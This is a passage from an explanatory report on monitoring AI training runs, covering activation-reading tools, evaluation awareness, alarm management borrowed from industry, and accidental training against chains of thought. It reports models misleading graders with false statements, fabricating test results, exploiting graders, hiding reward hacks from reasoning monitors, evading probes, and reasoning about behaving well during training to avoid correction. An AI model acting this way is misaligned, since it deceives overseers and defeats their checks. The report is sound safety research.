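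Researchers have used NLAs to help trace a training fault. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began, often before anything in the prompt suggested that language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

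Descriptions can also show reasoning that the model never writes down. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions described that line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the written output contained no such reasoning.

Anthropic used an NLA to estimate how often Opus 4.8 reasoned about graders without writing it down during reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes, translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each, and used a classifier to look for references to a grader. In about 5% of episodes, they found references that neither the prompt nor the model's text explained. In 0.5% of episodes, including some where the prompt did mention grading, the model appeared to be exploiting the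 grader.

These percentages are very uncertain, as Anthropic acknowledges. If one flagged token was enough to count an episode, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of episodes. In the similar test for evaluation awareness by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the classifier flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Sampling 50 tokens can also miss the reasoning. If it affects 20 tokens out of 5,000, a random sample of 50 has only an 18% chance of including any of them. Comparisons between stages of a run are therefore safer than any single rate, provided the method stays the same.

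For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an NLA to investigate transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. In one, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version won decisively in test runs, though it had no means of running the game. The NLA's descriptions referred to this passage as a fabricated summary. In another, the model handled a long emotional-support conversation well, but the descriptions referred to it as a graded exercise. Anthropic did not consider any of these patterns a sign of serious misalignment.

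Using NLAs on every episode would take a lot of compute. Fifty descriptions of up to 500 tokens each could total 25,000 tokens per episode, and up to 1.28 billion for each interval of the example run. A developer could more realistically apply them to a small random sample of episodes and to transcripts that a simpler monitor had flagged.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Anthropic also measured evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 along three directions in its activations, built from contrasting prompts, as the trait directions were. Simulated coding sessions tended to score higher than real ones, even when the simulations were based on real sessions. About 30% of those based on real sessions scored no higher than the median real session, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the activations did not distinguish the two kinds.

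The researchers then weakened these directions in 200 test scenarios. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, with particularly large rises in deception and cooperation with misuse. Weakening unrelated directions also increased misaligned behaviour, but by less, and weakening any direction made the answers somewhat worse. Evaluation awareness therefore probably explains only part of the increase.

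### How reasoning about tests changes during training

A single rate also does not show when in training the reasoning developed. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 look for written reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. Most long coding episodes contained such reasoning at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate changed little during the run. In environments meant to train good behaviour, where such reasoning is more worrying, the rate was about 5% at the end of the run.

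Anthropic saw that the trend was flat only after separating long episodes from short ones. Suppose 20% of short episodes and 60% of long ones mention a grader. If the share of long episodes grows from 30% to 70%, the overall rate rises from 32% to 48%, even though the rate within each group stays the same. A chart of the overall rate would raise an alarm about the model when only the mix of episode lengths had changed.

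*Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) found that metagaming, or reasoning about rewards or oversight outside the scenario a model has been given, increased during part of the training of OpenAI's o3. The study ran tests from Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, on checkpoints from that part of training. During reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training, the share of answers on alignment tests that mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in general rose on both alignment and engineering tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

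The increase could depend on small details of the prompt. In one test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, and its references to evaluation increased during training. They did not increase significantly in a version where a low score would block deployment. A monitor that used only the second version would have missed the change.

The model also increasingly used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice. A monitor that searched for a fixed list of words would have missed some of the increase in these references.

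Training between the end of this stage and o3's release had mixed effects. Metagaming barely fell in a test with an impossible coding task, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

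The last result looks like a success, but the model may only have learned to stop writing down its metagaming. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell the difference. The same uncertainty affects every monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, especially if training has rewarded or penalised that text.

Public checkpoints let researchers follow such reasoning through every stage of training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave the 32-billion-parameter model 444 harmful requests eight times each at successive checkpoints. They used a grading model to detect written reasoning about whether the request was a test. About 1.2% of the reasoning texts contained it at the end of pretraining. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning and fell sharply after preference tuning. It rose again during reinforcement learning,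 by about half on average between steps 50 and 2,300.

The training data probably explain the first rise. On 6,735 safety prompts used in both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, 21% of the supervised fine-tuning answers mentioned a test. In preference tuning, 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones did. That gap should, if anything, have encouraged the habit, but Bharadwaj and Kirk think the lower overall rate had more influence. They could not check the answers from reinforcement learning because Olmo's developers had not released them.

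They also compared answers to the same request to see whether the model refused more often when it mentioned a test. Reinforcement learning seemed to strengthen this tendency, but the results varied greatly between checkpoints. The rise in awareness is therefore better established than its effect on behaviour.

A model can also reason about how training will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts from standard tests, GLM-5.3 sometimes considered whether a bad action now would make similar actions more likely later. The tests did not mention training, and the researchers had not tried to prompt such reasoning. In their examples, the model appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. A model with harmful goals could reason the same way and behave well during training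 to avoid correction.

Højmark and Newman suspect that this reasoning grew out of metagaming during reinforcement learning, but developers cannot tell from a finished model when the reasoning began. They therefore urge developers to search training episodes from the whole run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

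### Patterns that people can use

A pattern found in thousands of episodes is useful only if a person can recognise and check it. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on transcripts from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest. They trained a model with 235 billion weights in two runs of 25 steps, with 128 games per step. They then ran the transcripts through a smaller Gemma model and used an SAE on its activations to find features that became more or less common during training. The features therefore describe the text of the games, and a developer could use them without access to the trained model's internals.

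The researchers turned individual features, groups of related features and summaries by language models into short descriptions of how play had changed. They tested whether each description helped other language models distinguish excerpts of early games from excerpts of late ones. The descriptions helped for 26 of the 29 feature groups, nine of the 20 individual features and three of the 14 summaries.

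The descriptions helped people less. In a test of 18 descriptions with 32 volunteers, one about dividing the map into spheres of influence improved accuracy by 52 percentage points. Another, about switching to foreign languages, reduced it by 28 points, partly because some of the excerpts contained no examples of it. Only one of the summaries improved accuracy, although three experts had earlier rated summaries the most helpful kind of description. Developers should therefore test descriptions on the people who will use them rather than rely on how useful they sound.

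One feature gave an early sign that the second run was failing. The two runs had similar rewards until step 9, but from step 6 a classifier using 20 features could largely tell their games apart. The difference came from a feature for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game, which the model learned to do only in the successful run. This is weak evidence that the method can predict failure, because there were only two runs and the feature was identified after the outcome was known. A simple count of successful tool calls might have worked as well once someone knew what to look for.

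The researchers also used the features to find a case of reward hacking. The model received a small reward for each message it sent, and it learned to send the same message repeatedly. When the researchers read the games, they found that it had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A text search confirmed both behaviors. A reviewer can check a finding like this in a few minutes, and the developer can fix the reward that caused it.

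## Alarms that people can act on

Transcript screens, classifiers and control charts can together raise far more flags than people can investigate, so the developer has to decide which flags should interrupt a person. Industrial plant operators have had this problem for decades. Reports on major accidents have often listed poor alarm systems as a contributing factor, according to IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), international standard IEC 62682.

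### What counts as an alarm

IEC adapted its standard from an American one, ISA-18.2. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) gives the American definition, in which an alarm is a sound or display that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or other abnormal condition "requiring a timely response".

exida's *Alarm Management*, a guide from a plant-safety consultancy, goes through this definition phrase by phrase. A limit that only triggers a log entry or an automatic correction is not an alarm. A message that informs an engineer or a manager is not one either, because an alarm has to reach the operator. A training run has no operator at a console, so the developer has to appoint someone: a named person, on call, with the time and access to respond.

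The standards use the term "alert" for most other notices of trouble. As exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* explains, an alert also reports an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action. It does not meet the criteria for an alarm, often because nothing bad will happen soon if people wait. A prompt means the system is waiting for someone to act. The table applies these terms to the example run.

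| Kind of notice | Example | What someone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The honesty signal falls past its fixed limit | The person on call tests the latest checkpoint within a day |
| Alert | Output entropy has fallen slowly for a week | The team discusses it at its next meeting |
| Prompt | The run is waiting for approval of new training data | Someone approves or rejects the data |
| Log entry | One of the 4,800 recorded numbers | Nothing |
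| Dashboard | A live graph of all 12 signals | Nothing, though anyone may look |

A signal that requires no response is not an alarm, even if it moves a lot. For example, formatting features grow early in healthy reinforcement learning, and nobody needs to act on that growth. A dashboard can't replace an alarm, because nobody may be looking at it when it shows a serious change.

### Milford Haven, 1994

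On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire that led to the shutdown of the crude distillation unit, and by the end of the morning only one unit of the neighbouring cracking plant was still running, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE.

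In that unit, liquid hydrocarbon kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon. This formed a cloud that reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the disturbance began.

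According to HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. The control panel had no overview display of the process, so the operators, working from a list of alarms, could not easily see that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it.

HSE concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

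### Floods and the working figures

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives the usual thresholds of more than ten alarms in ten minutes for the start of a flood and fewer than five in ten minutes for its end. The operators at Milford Haven faced about 25 times the rate at which a flood begins.

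The same guidance collects targets for one operator console from ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms left active for a day or so | under 5 (ISA, IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
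| Split by priority | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | no figure |

The target of one alarm per ten minutes comes from the time an operator needs to assess the situation, act and see the process begin to recover. ISA says an operator can manage at most about 12 alarms an hour, but notes that not everyone agrees and that the right figure depends on how complex the response is. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to recalibrate the targets.

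A training run requires drastic recalibration. Suppose the example run takes 20 days, with 1,000 steps a day and one measurement every 72 minutes, and that someone needs four hours to respond properly to an alarm by checking the software, running behavioural tests and reading transcripts. A person working eight hours a day could then answer 40 alarms during the run if they did nothing else. If the developer wants alarms to take up no more than 5% of that person's time, the limit is two alarms in the whole run.

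### What false alarms do to the response

Alarm fatigue happens when people get so many alarms that they become less sensitive to them and respond late or not at all. The best measurements come from hospitals, where monitors sound constantly and most alarms need no action. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours in patients' rooms at a children's hospital. Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on an ordinary ward.

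The researchers then measured how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room when an alarm sounded with no clinician present. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters within |
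|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after many non-actionable alarms as after few. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest quarter of responses became much slower. Fatigue may not be the only reason, since a nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may simply be busier, and the sample was too small to adjust for workload.

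The nurses also seem to have known a good deal about which alarms mattered. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that its nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, compared with seven minutes for all alarms. They could draw on what they knew of the patient, while a researcher who gets an alarm from a $T^2$ chart has much less information to judge it by.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) found in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* that clear priorities can keep responses to the most serious alarms fast even when alarms are frequent. Three Swedish emergency departments recorded 396,011 alarms in two months, 85% of them for technical faults such as loose electrodes. Staff confirmed severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and minor ones after 132 seconds. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow the response to severe alarms by one second,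 but only 4.8 to slow the response to minor ones by the same amount. The researchers measured how quickly staff confirmed alarms, which is not the same as treating the patient, and they could not distinguish true alarms from false ones.

Staff in those departments were also unsure who was responsible for the alarms. One physician described alarms that kept beeping because everyone assumed someone else would deal with them. The same could easily happen to a message in a channel with 40 researchers, which is a good reason to name one person to respond.

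### Giving every alarm a cause and a response

Rationalisation is a review in which a team decides whether each proposed alarm should exist. For each one, the team records the likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the response and the time available for it. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* requires that every alarm have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. Plants usually set an alarm's priority from a grid that combines the severity of the consequence with the time available, according to NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022).

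In a training run, the time limit can come from how long checkpoints are kept. Suppose the developer keeps only the checkpoints from the last 2,000 steps. A multivariate moving-average (MEWMA) chart might take about 800 steps on average to detect a moderate shift, as in the simulations with ten signals. The developer would then have 1,200 steps, or about 29 hours, to act before losing the last checkpoint from before the shift. Three alarms for the example run might look like this.

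| Alarm | Likely cause | If nobody responds | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump on the $T^2$ chart | New data, a software fault or an unknown internal change | Training continues from damaged weights | Check recent changes, then test the checkpoint | 24 hours |
| Lasting shift on the MEWMA chart | Harmful data or reward hacking | The last good checkpoint is gone | Keep that checkpoint and run behavioural tests | 29 hours |
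| Many flagged episodes in one environment | A loophole in the task | Training keeps rewarding the behaviour | Read ten transcripts and fix or withdraw the task | 4 hours |

Rationalisation can delete a true alarm. A team that cannot name the cause of a change in a dictionary feature will be tempted to drop the alarm, even though the change might be the only sign of a fault that nobody has seen before. The second and third columns therefore need to allow "unknown" as an answer, but the response and the time limit do not.

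### Deadbands and delays

A reading that hovers around a limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. A deadband prevents this by using a lower limit for clearing the alarm than for raising it. With 12 signals, a $T^2$ chart with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a limit of 32.9. Successive readings of 33.5, 32.0, 34.1, 31.8 and 33.2 would raise three alarms for one condition. The same readings would raise only one alarm if it cleared only below 26.2, the limit for a 1% false-alarm rate.

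A second fault that begins while the first alarm is still active may go unnoticed, because the chart does not raise a new alarm. The developer can reduce this risk by raising a new alarm whenever a different signal becomes the main contributor to $T^2$.

A delay rule raises an alarm only if the condition lasts. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), so a 30-second delay would have prevented most of them. A training-run monitor can apply a similar rule by requiring several high measurements in a row. OperAItor requires three.

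A rule of three would miss any disturbance that affected only one or two measurements, and such a disturbance could last up to 100 steps. A batch of corrupted data could do lasting damage in that time, even if most signals then returned to within their limits. A second, much higher limit with no delay would catch the largest of these disturbances. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) places deadbands and delays after rationalisation. They are a poor substitute for it, because delaying a useless alarm does not make it useful.

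### Grouping alarms and suppressing expected ones

One cause can set off many alarms. Suppose the developer updates the classifier that looks for cheating, and the new version flags 5% of harmless episodes instead of 1%. If there are 256 environments with 200 episodes each, and 11 flags in an environment trigger an alarm, about 100 environments would raise an alarm at the same measurement. A useful system would group these into one alarm that gives the classifier update as the suspected cause and lists the affected environments.

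But one of those environments may really have begun to reward cheating, and people may dismiss its flags because the group as a whole has an innocent explanation. Sorting the list by number of flags can make such a case easier to spot. If one environment has 40 flags and the others have about ten, it still needs a separate look.

Suppression goes further and turns off alarms that a planned change is sure to cause. *Alarm handling*, HPOG's checklist for plant managers, includes a question about whether alarm overload is worse during start-up and shutdown. NIH describes a common remedy, in which software changes the alarm limits and priorities to match the equipment's operating state. According to exida, the US Chemical Safety Board listed the lack of such state-based alarms and the lack of rationalisation among the contributing factors in a 2018 gas-well blowout in Oklahoma that killed five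 workers.

Planned changes in a training run are mostly new stages, data mixtures and learning rates. Suppressing every alarm for the first 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning would avoid a flood of alarms, but it would also hide a harmful change in the part of the stage where the model may change fastest. The developer should suppress only the alarms for unusual amounts of change, such as those from $T^2$ and KL divergence. The fixed limits on trait signals, which come from behavioural tests, mean the same thing in every stage and can stay on.

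### Shelving and review

An operator who already knows about a faulty sensor can shelve its alarm, which silences it for a limited time. The time limit is essential. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), an intensive-care nurse recalled that a patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped while a colleague was facing away. Somebody had silenced the blood-pressure alarm, so nobody noticed in time. The patient survived but recovered less well than the staff had hoped.

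EEMUA 191 sets targets of fewer than 30 shelved alarms and no unauthorised suppression, according to IChemE's *Alarm management practical guide* (2021). A limit of 30 is too high to be useful for a run with 12 signals, where a limit of one or two is enough. If a data-loading fault makes the gradient norm unreliable, the person on call could shelve that alarm for 500 steps, or ten measurements, and record a name and a reason. The expiry should be set in steps because a 12-hour shelf could expire while the run is paused, before it takes any new measurements. The shelved alarm would not report a real change in the gradient norm during those ten measurements, although the $T^2$ chart might still respond to the change's effects on other signals.

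Alarm systems also deteriorate as sensors and conditions change, so ISA calls for monitoring the alarms continuously, assessing them periodically against targets and conducting a wider audit of working practices. IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most often for no good reason. It also recommends testing a proposed change on the past month's or year's alarms. An AI developer can do this easily, because the signals from past runs are already on disk and replaying them against a new limit takes seconds.

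Reviewing alarms by their past detections works poorly for rare faults. A fault that occurs in one run in 100 has a 37% chance of not occurring in 100 runs, so a team that deletes every alarm with no true detection in that period may delete some of its most important ones. Replaying a known fault is a fairer test of such alarms than checking their history.

### An alarm budget for the example run

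An alarm budget is the number of false alarms that the developer is willing to investigate. Suppose the example run uses a $T^2$ chart for sudden changes and a MEWMA chart for small lasting ones. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per measurement, the expected number of false alarms in the run is

$$400 \times 2 \times 0.001 = 0.8.$$

If false alarms occurred independently, 45% of healthy runs would have none. The total is within the limit of two alarms per run derived above, but the proposed count of flagged episodes in each environment would add about one false alarm per run, bringing the total to 1.8. Giving each of the 12 signals its own chart with the same false-alarm rate would add another 4.8.

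Autocorrelation could push false alarms over budget even if the developer adds no new alarms. At the level in Wu's simulations, it would raise the MEWMA chart's share from 0.4 false alarms to about three, so the developer has to check on healthy runs that the chart's false-alarm rate is actually 0.1%.

### How many of the alarms would be real

A low false-alarm rate does not mean that most alarms are true. Let $F$ mean that a fault has appeared at a given measurement and $A$ that the charts raise an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

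$$P(F\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(A\mid F)\,P(F)+P(A\mid \text{no }F)\,P(\text{no }F)}.$$

Suppose one run in ten develops a fault, and the charts raise one alarm for 90% of these faults. With 400 measurements in a run, $P(F)$, the probability that a fault starts at a given measurement, is 0.1/400, or 0.00025. The two charts together have a false-alarm rate of about 0.002 per measurement. The share of alarms that are real is then 0.000225/(0.000225 + 0.002), or about 10%.

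The table repeats the calculation for other cases. It keeps detection at 90% throughout, which flatters the strictest limit.

| Runs with a real fault | False-alarm rate 0.27% per chart | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 17% | 36% | 85% |
| 1 in 10 | 4% | 10% | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The share of true alarms in the middle column is about as low as in the hospitals. It is a little below the 12.9% in intensive care if one run in ten has a fault, and about the same as the 1.0% on the ward if one run in 100 does. A later study at a children's hospital found that only 50 of 11,745 alarms, or 0.4%, were actionable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time*. The person on call for a training run would hear far fewer alarms than a nurse does, but might still learn to ignore them. Bonafide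 and colleagues point to laboratory experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore alarms that were usually false.

An alarm is much more likely to reflect a real fault if a second test is also positive. Suppose a behavioural test detects 80% of real faults and gives a false positive for 5% of healthy checkpoints, and its errors are independent of the charts' errors. A positive result then raises a 10% chance of a real fault to 64%, and a 1.1% chance to 15%.

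### When the fault is rare and new

An AI developer could object that plant figures have little to do with training runs. They assume faults that operators meet often, recognise and know how to fix. When a pump fails, for example, the alarm sounds and the operator starts the spare. The faults that worry AI developers are rare, some have never occurred, and there is no similarly ready fix for a model that has begun to deceive its graders.

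The objection is right about the numbers. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* argues that even plants should aim for the right number of alarms for the circumstances, not a fixed number. The objection is less convincing about the need for a response, because plants also have faults with no ready remedy. In four of the 20 fault scenarios in *OperAItor*, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions evaluated could save the run, leaving the plant's independent protective system as the last resort. HSE accepts "timely assessment" as a purpose of an alarm, so the response to an unfamiliar fault can be an investigation, which means keeping the checkpoint, looking for recent changes, running the tests and reading the transcripts.

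If faults are so rare that 99 alarms in 100 are false, a developer will want to tighten the limits. This delays the detection of a large, lasting fault by only a few measurements. If the signals shift by a combined four standard deviations, cutting the false-alarm rate of the $T^2$ chart from 0.1% to 0.01% lengthens the average detection time from about four measurements to about eight, assuming independent measurements. Brief or small changes become much harder to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, the $T^2$ chart already needs about 400 measurements, the length of the whole run, and the stricter limit would raise this to about 3,000.

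The time needed to investigate alarms is a better guide for setting their limits than the share of alarms that are true. If one run in 100 has a fault and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the team would investigate about 89 false alarms for each real fault it found. At four hours each, that is about 360 hours, or a little over two months' work for one person. This is a lot of work to find a fault that only wastes some computing time, but very little to find one that could lead to the release of a dangerous model. The developer should set the limits by how many alarms people can investigate properly, even if nearly all turn out to be false.

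AI agents could do the first checks on alarms, which would make room for more of them. In OperAItor, agents using three of the four language models cut the number of plant stops from 18 in 20 scenarios to between five and eight when the system also checked their proposed actions. With the weakest model, checking actions against fixed rules reduced the stops from 13 to seven, but using a language model as judge raised them to 15. The agents were working with known types of fault, so these results only modestly support using agents on new ones.

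The developer also cannot know the detection rate for a new kind of fault. The calculations above assume 90%, but the true rate could be 30%. If one run in ten has a fault, a run without any alarm has a 1.1% chance of having a fault when the detection rate is 90%, and a 7% chance when it is 30%.

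## Keeping the monitor itself reliable

A run may finish without an alarm because the monitor was broken and missed a fault. Plant engineers distinguish process faults, which are problems in the plant, from sensor faults, which are problems with a measurement. A sensor fault can lead to a process fault, as it did in the OperAItor tests when the controllers acted on readings from the biased pressure sensor.

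### How plants guard against bad sensors

Engineers often install several sensors to measure the same quantity. If two sensors disagree, the engineer can tell that one is wrong, but not which. With three, the engineer can use the median. If three thermometers read 80, 81 and 95 degrees, the median is 81 and the third thermometer needs checking.

Having three sensors doesn't help if all three have the same fault, such as a shared calibration mistake. Three honesty directions extracted with different prompts would protect a training monitor against one badly written set of prompts, but not against software that loads the wrong checkpoint, because all three would use the same wrong activations. A classifier that reads transcripts is a better second sensor because it uses different data and code.

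Some sensor faults are silent. A sensor stuck at a normal value gives readings that look like those from a healthy plant, so engineers run periodic proof tests, in which they create the condition the sensor should detect and check whether it responds. If a device fails silently at a rate of $\lambda$ per measurement and engineers test it every $T$ measurements, it is broken for about $\lambda T/2$ of the time. Suppose a training monitor fails silently once in 4,000 measurements on average, which is the length of ten example runs. It would be broken about 5% of the time with one test per run, and about 0.5% of the time with a test every 40 measurements.

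Engineers also recalibrate sensors against a known standard. In training, a saved checkpoint could serve as the standard. Every 2,000 steps, the developer of the example run could run the current monitoring code on the starting checkpoint. Its weights have not changed, so every signal measured on fixed prompts should match the value recorded at the start, apart from rounding. If one doesn't, someone has probably changed the prompts, the software or the number format. This proposed check would add only one measurement to every 40.

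### Directions that go stale

A trait direction can pass that test and still become a poor measure of the trait in later checkpoints, because training can change how the model represents it. In the evidence described earlier, an early sycophancy direction kept working, but a probe for reading a forbidden file became less reliable.

To test for this, the developer can extract the direction again from the current checkpoint, using the same system prompts and questions, and compute the cosine between the old and new directions, $c = d_{\text{old}}\cdot d_{\text{new}}$. If the model then moves a distance $m$ along the new direction alone, its projection onto the old direction changes by only $cm$, which is 90% of the movement at a cosine of 0.9 and 30% at 0.3.

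Extraction is noisy, so no fixed cosine threshold can establish that a direction is stale. To measure this noise, the developer should also extract the direction twice from the same checkpoint, using a different half of the questions each time. If those two versions have a cosine of only 0.85, a cosine of 0.83 between checkpoints is no evidence of change.

A more direct test is to check whether the old direction still separates the current model's activations under honest and dishonest instructions. In the forbidden-file experiment, a refitted probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, so the model still represented the information and the problem was the old probe. The developer should score both the old and refitted directions on prompts that weren't used to extract either one.

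The distance between the two mean activations also matters, but the cosine doesn't measure it because both directions have length 1. If the distance falls from 10 to 2, the instructions have much less effect on the model. The model may have learned to ignore requests to lie or stopped responding to requests for honesty, and only behavioural tests can show which.

A developer who replaces a stale direction can measure the saved checkpoints along the new one to give the new signal a full history, and can keep charting the old direction alongside it for a while. The new signal should not start from zero, because that would erase the record of all movement so far, much as a sliding baseline does.

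### When training works against the monitor

Training can also change what a model reveals to a monitor. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

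During training, hacking-related wording in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while cheating increased.

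In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

These results concern text, and training against activations could work differently. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that models could learn to evade some activation probes, but not monitors that pooled activations over all generated tokens. That is encouraging for monitors that cover whole answers, but much larger models might still learn to evade them in longer training.

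### Reasoning that reached the reward

Anthropic had a similar accident in models that it released. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes involved using a computer through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. Anthropic otherwise avoids training against reasoning, though the filters for some fine-tuning data also had access to it.

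The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it lasted through the training of at least three models before Anthropic disclosed it on 7 April 2026. In a comment on Redwood Research's article about the error, a reader quotes a later figure of 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and adds that Opus 4.8 was affected much less.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or "chain of thought", is the model's written reasoning), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after an earlier, separate error. That error exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. If a developer cannot be confident that training follows its plan, outsiders have little reason to trust safety assessments that depend on training having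 done so. However, Redwood does not consider the incidents representative of Anthropic's safety work, because the company relied little on written reasoning to assess risk.

Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed the model, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, models try to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. With long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview was also more capable in general, so this does not show that the error caused the increase. Anthropic judged that its errors posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

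One reader objected that the exposure should not have mattered, because the reward in such tasks depends on whether the model finished them. Another replied that a model grading the work could easily penalise a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's account supports the reply, since preference models, which score a model's answers, received the reasoning in some cases.

OpenAI built an automated scanner and found similar accidents in its past runs. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company's post about them, reports no clear loss in how well people can monitor the affected models through their reasoning, but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research reviewed the post, mostly agreed, and gave an example of what the evidence could miss.

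The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a misaligned goal in one in 1,000 of those, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be only 15 in every million training episodes (the review gives 150, apparently an arithmetic slip). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing any average.

Such damage can also persist after the run ends. Anthropic started Mythos Preview's training with reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, and some of those models' predecessors had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer who fixes the pipeline still has to consider where the next model's first examples come from.

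### A check that would have raised an alarm

Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes contain reasoning that should not be there, the chance that all 100 samples are clean is $0.92^{100}$, or about one in 4,000. The inspector has to know that reasoning does not belong there, and Redwood suspects that miscommunication may have been part of the problem. Redwood estimates that noticing the fault in the earlier models would have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks, though it calls these estimates speculative.

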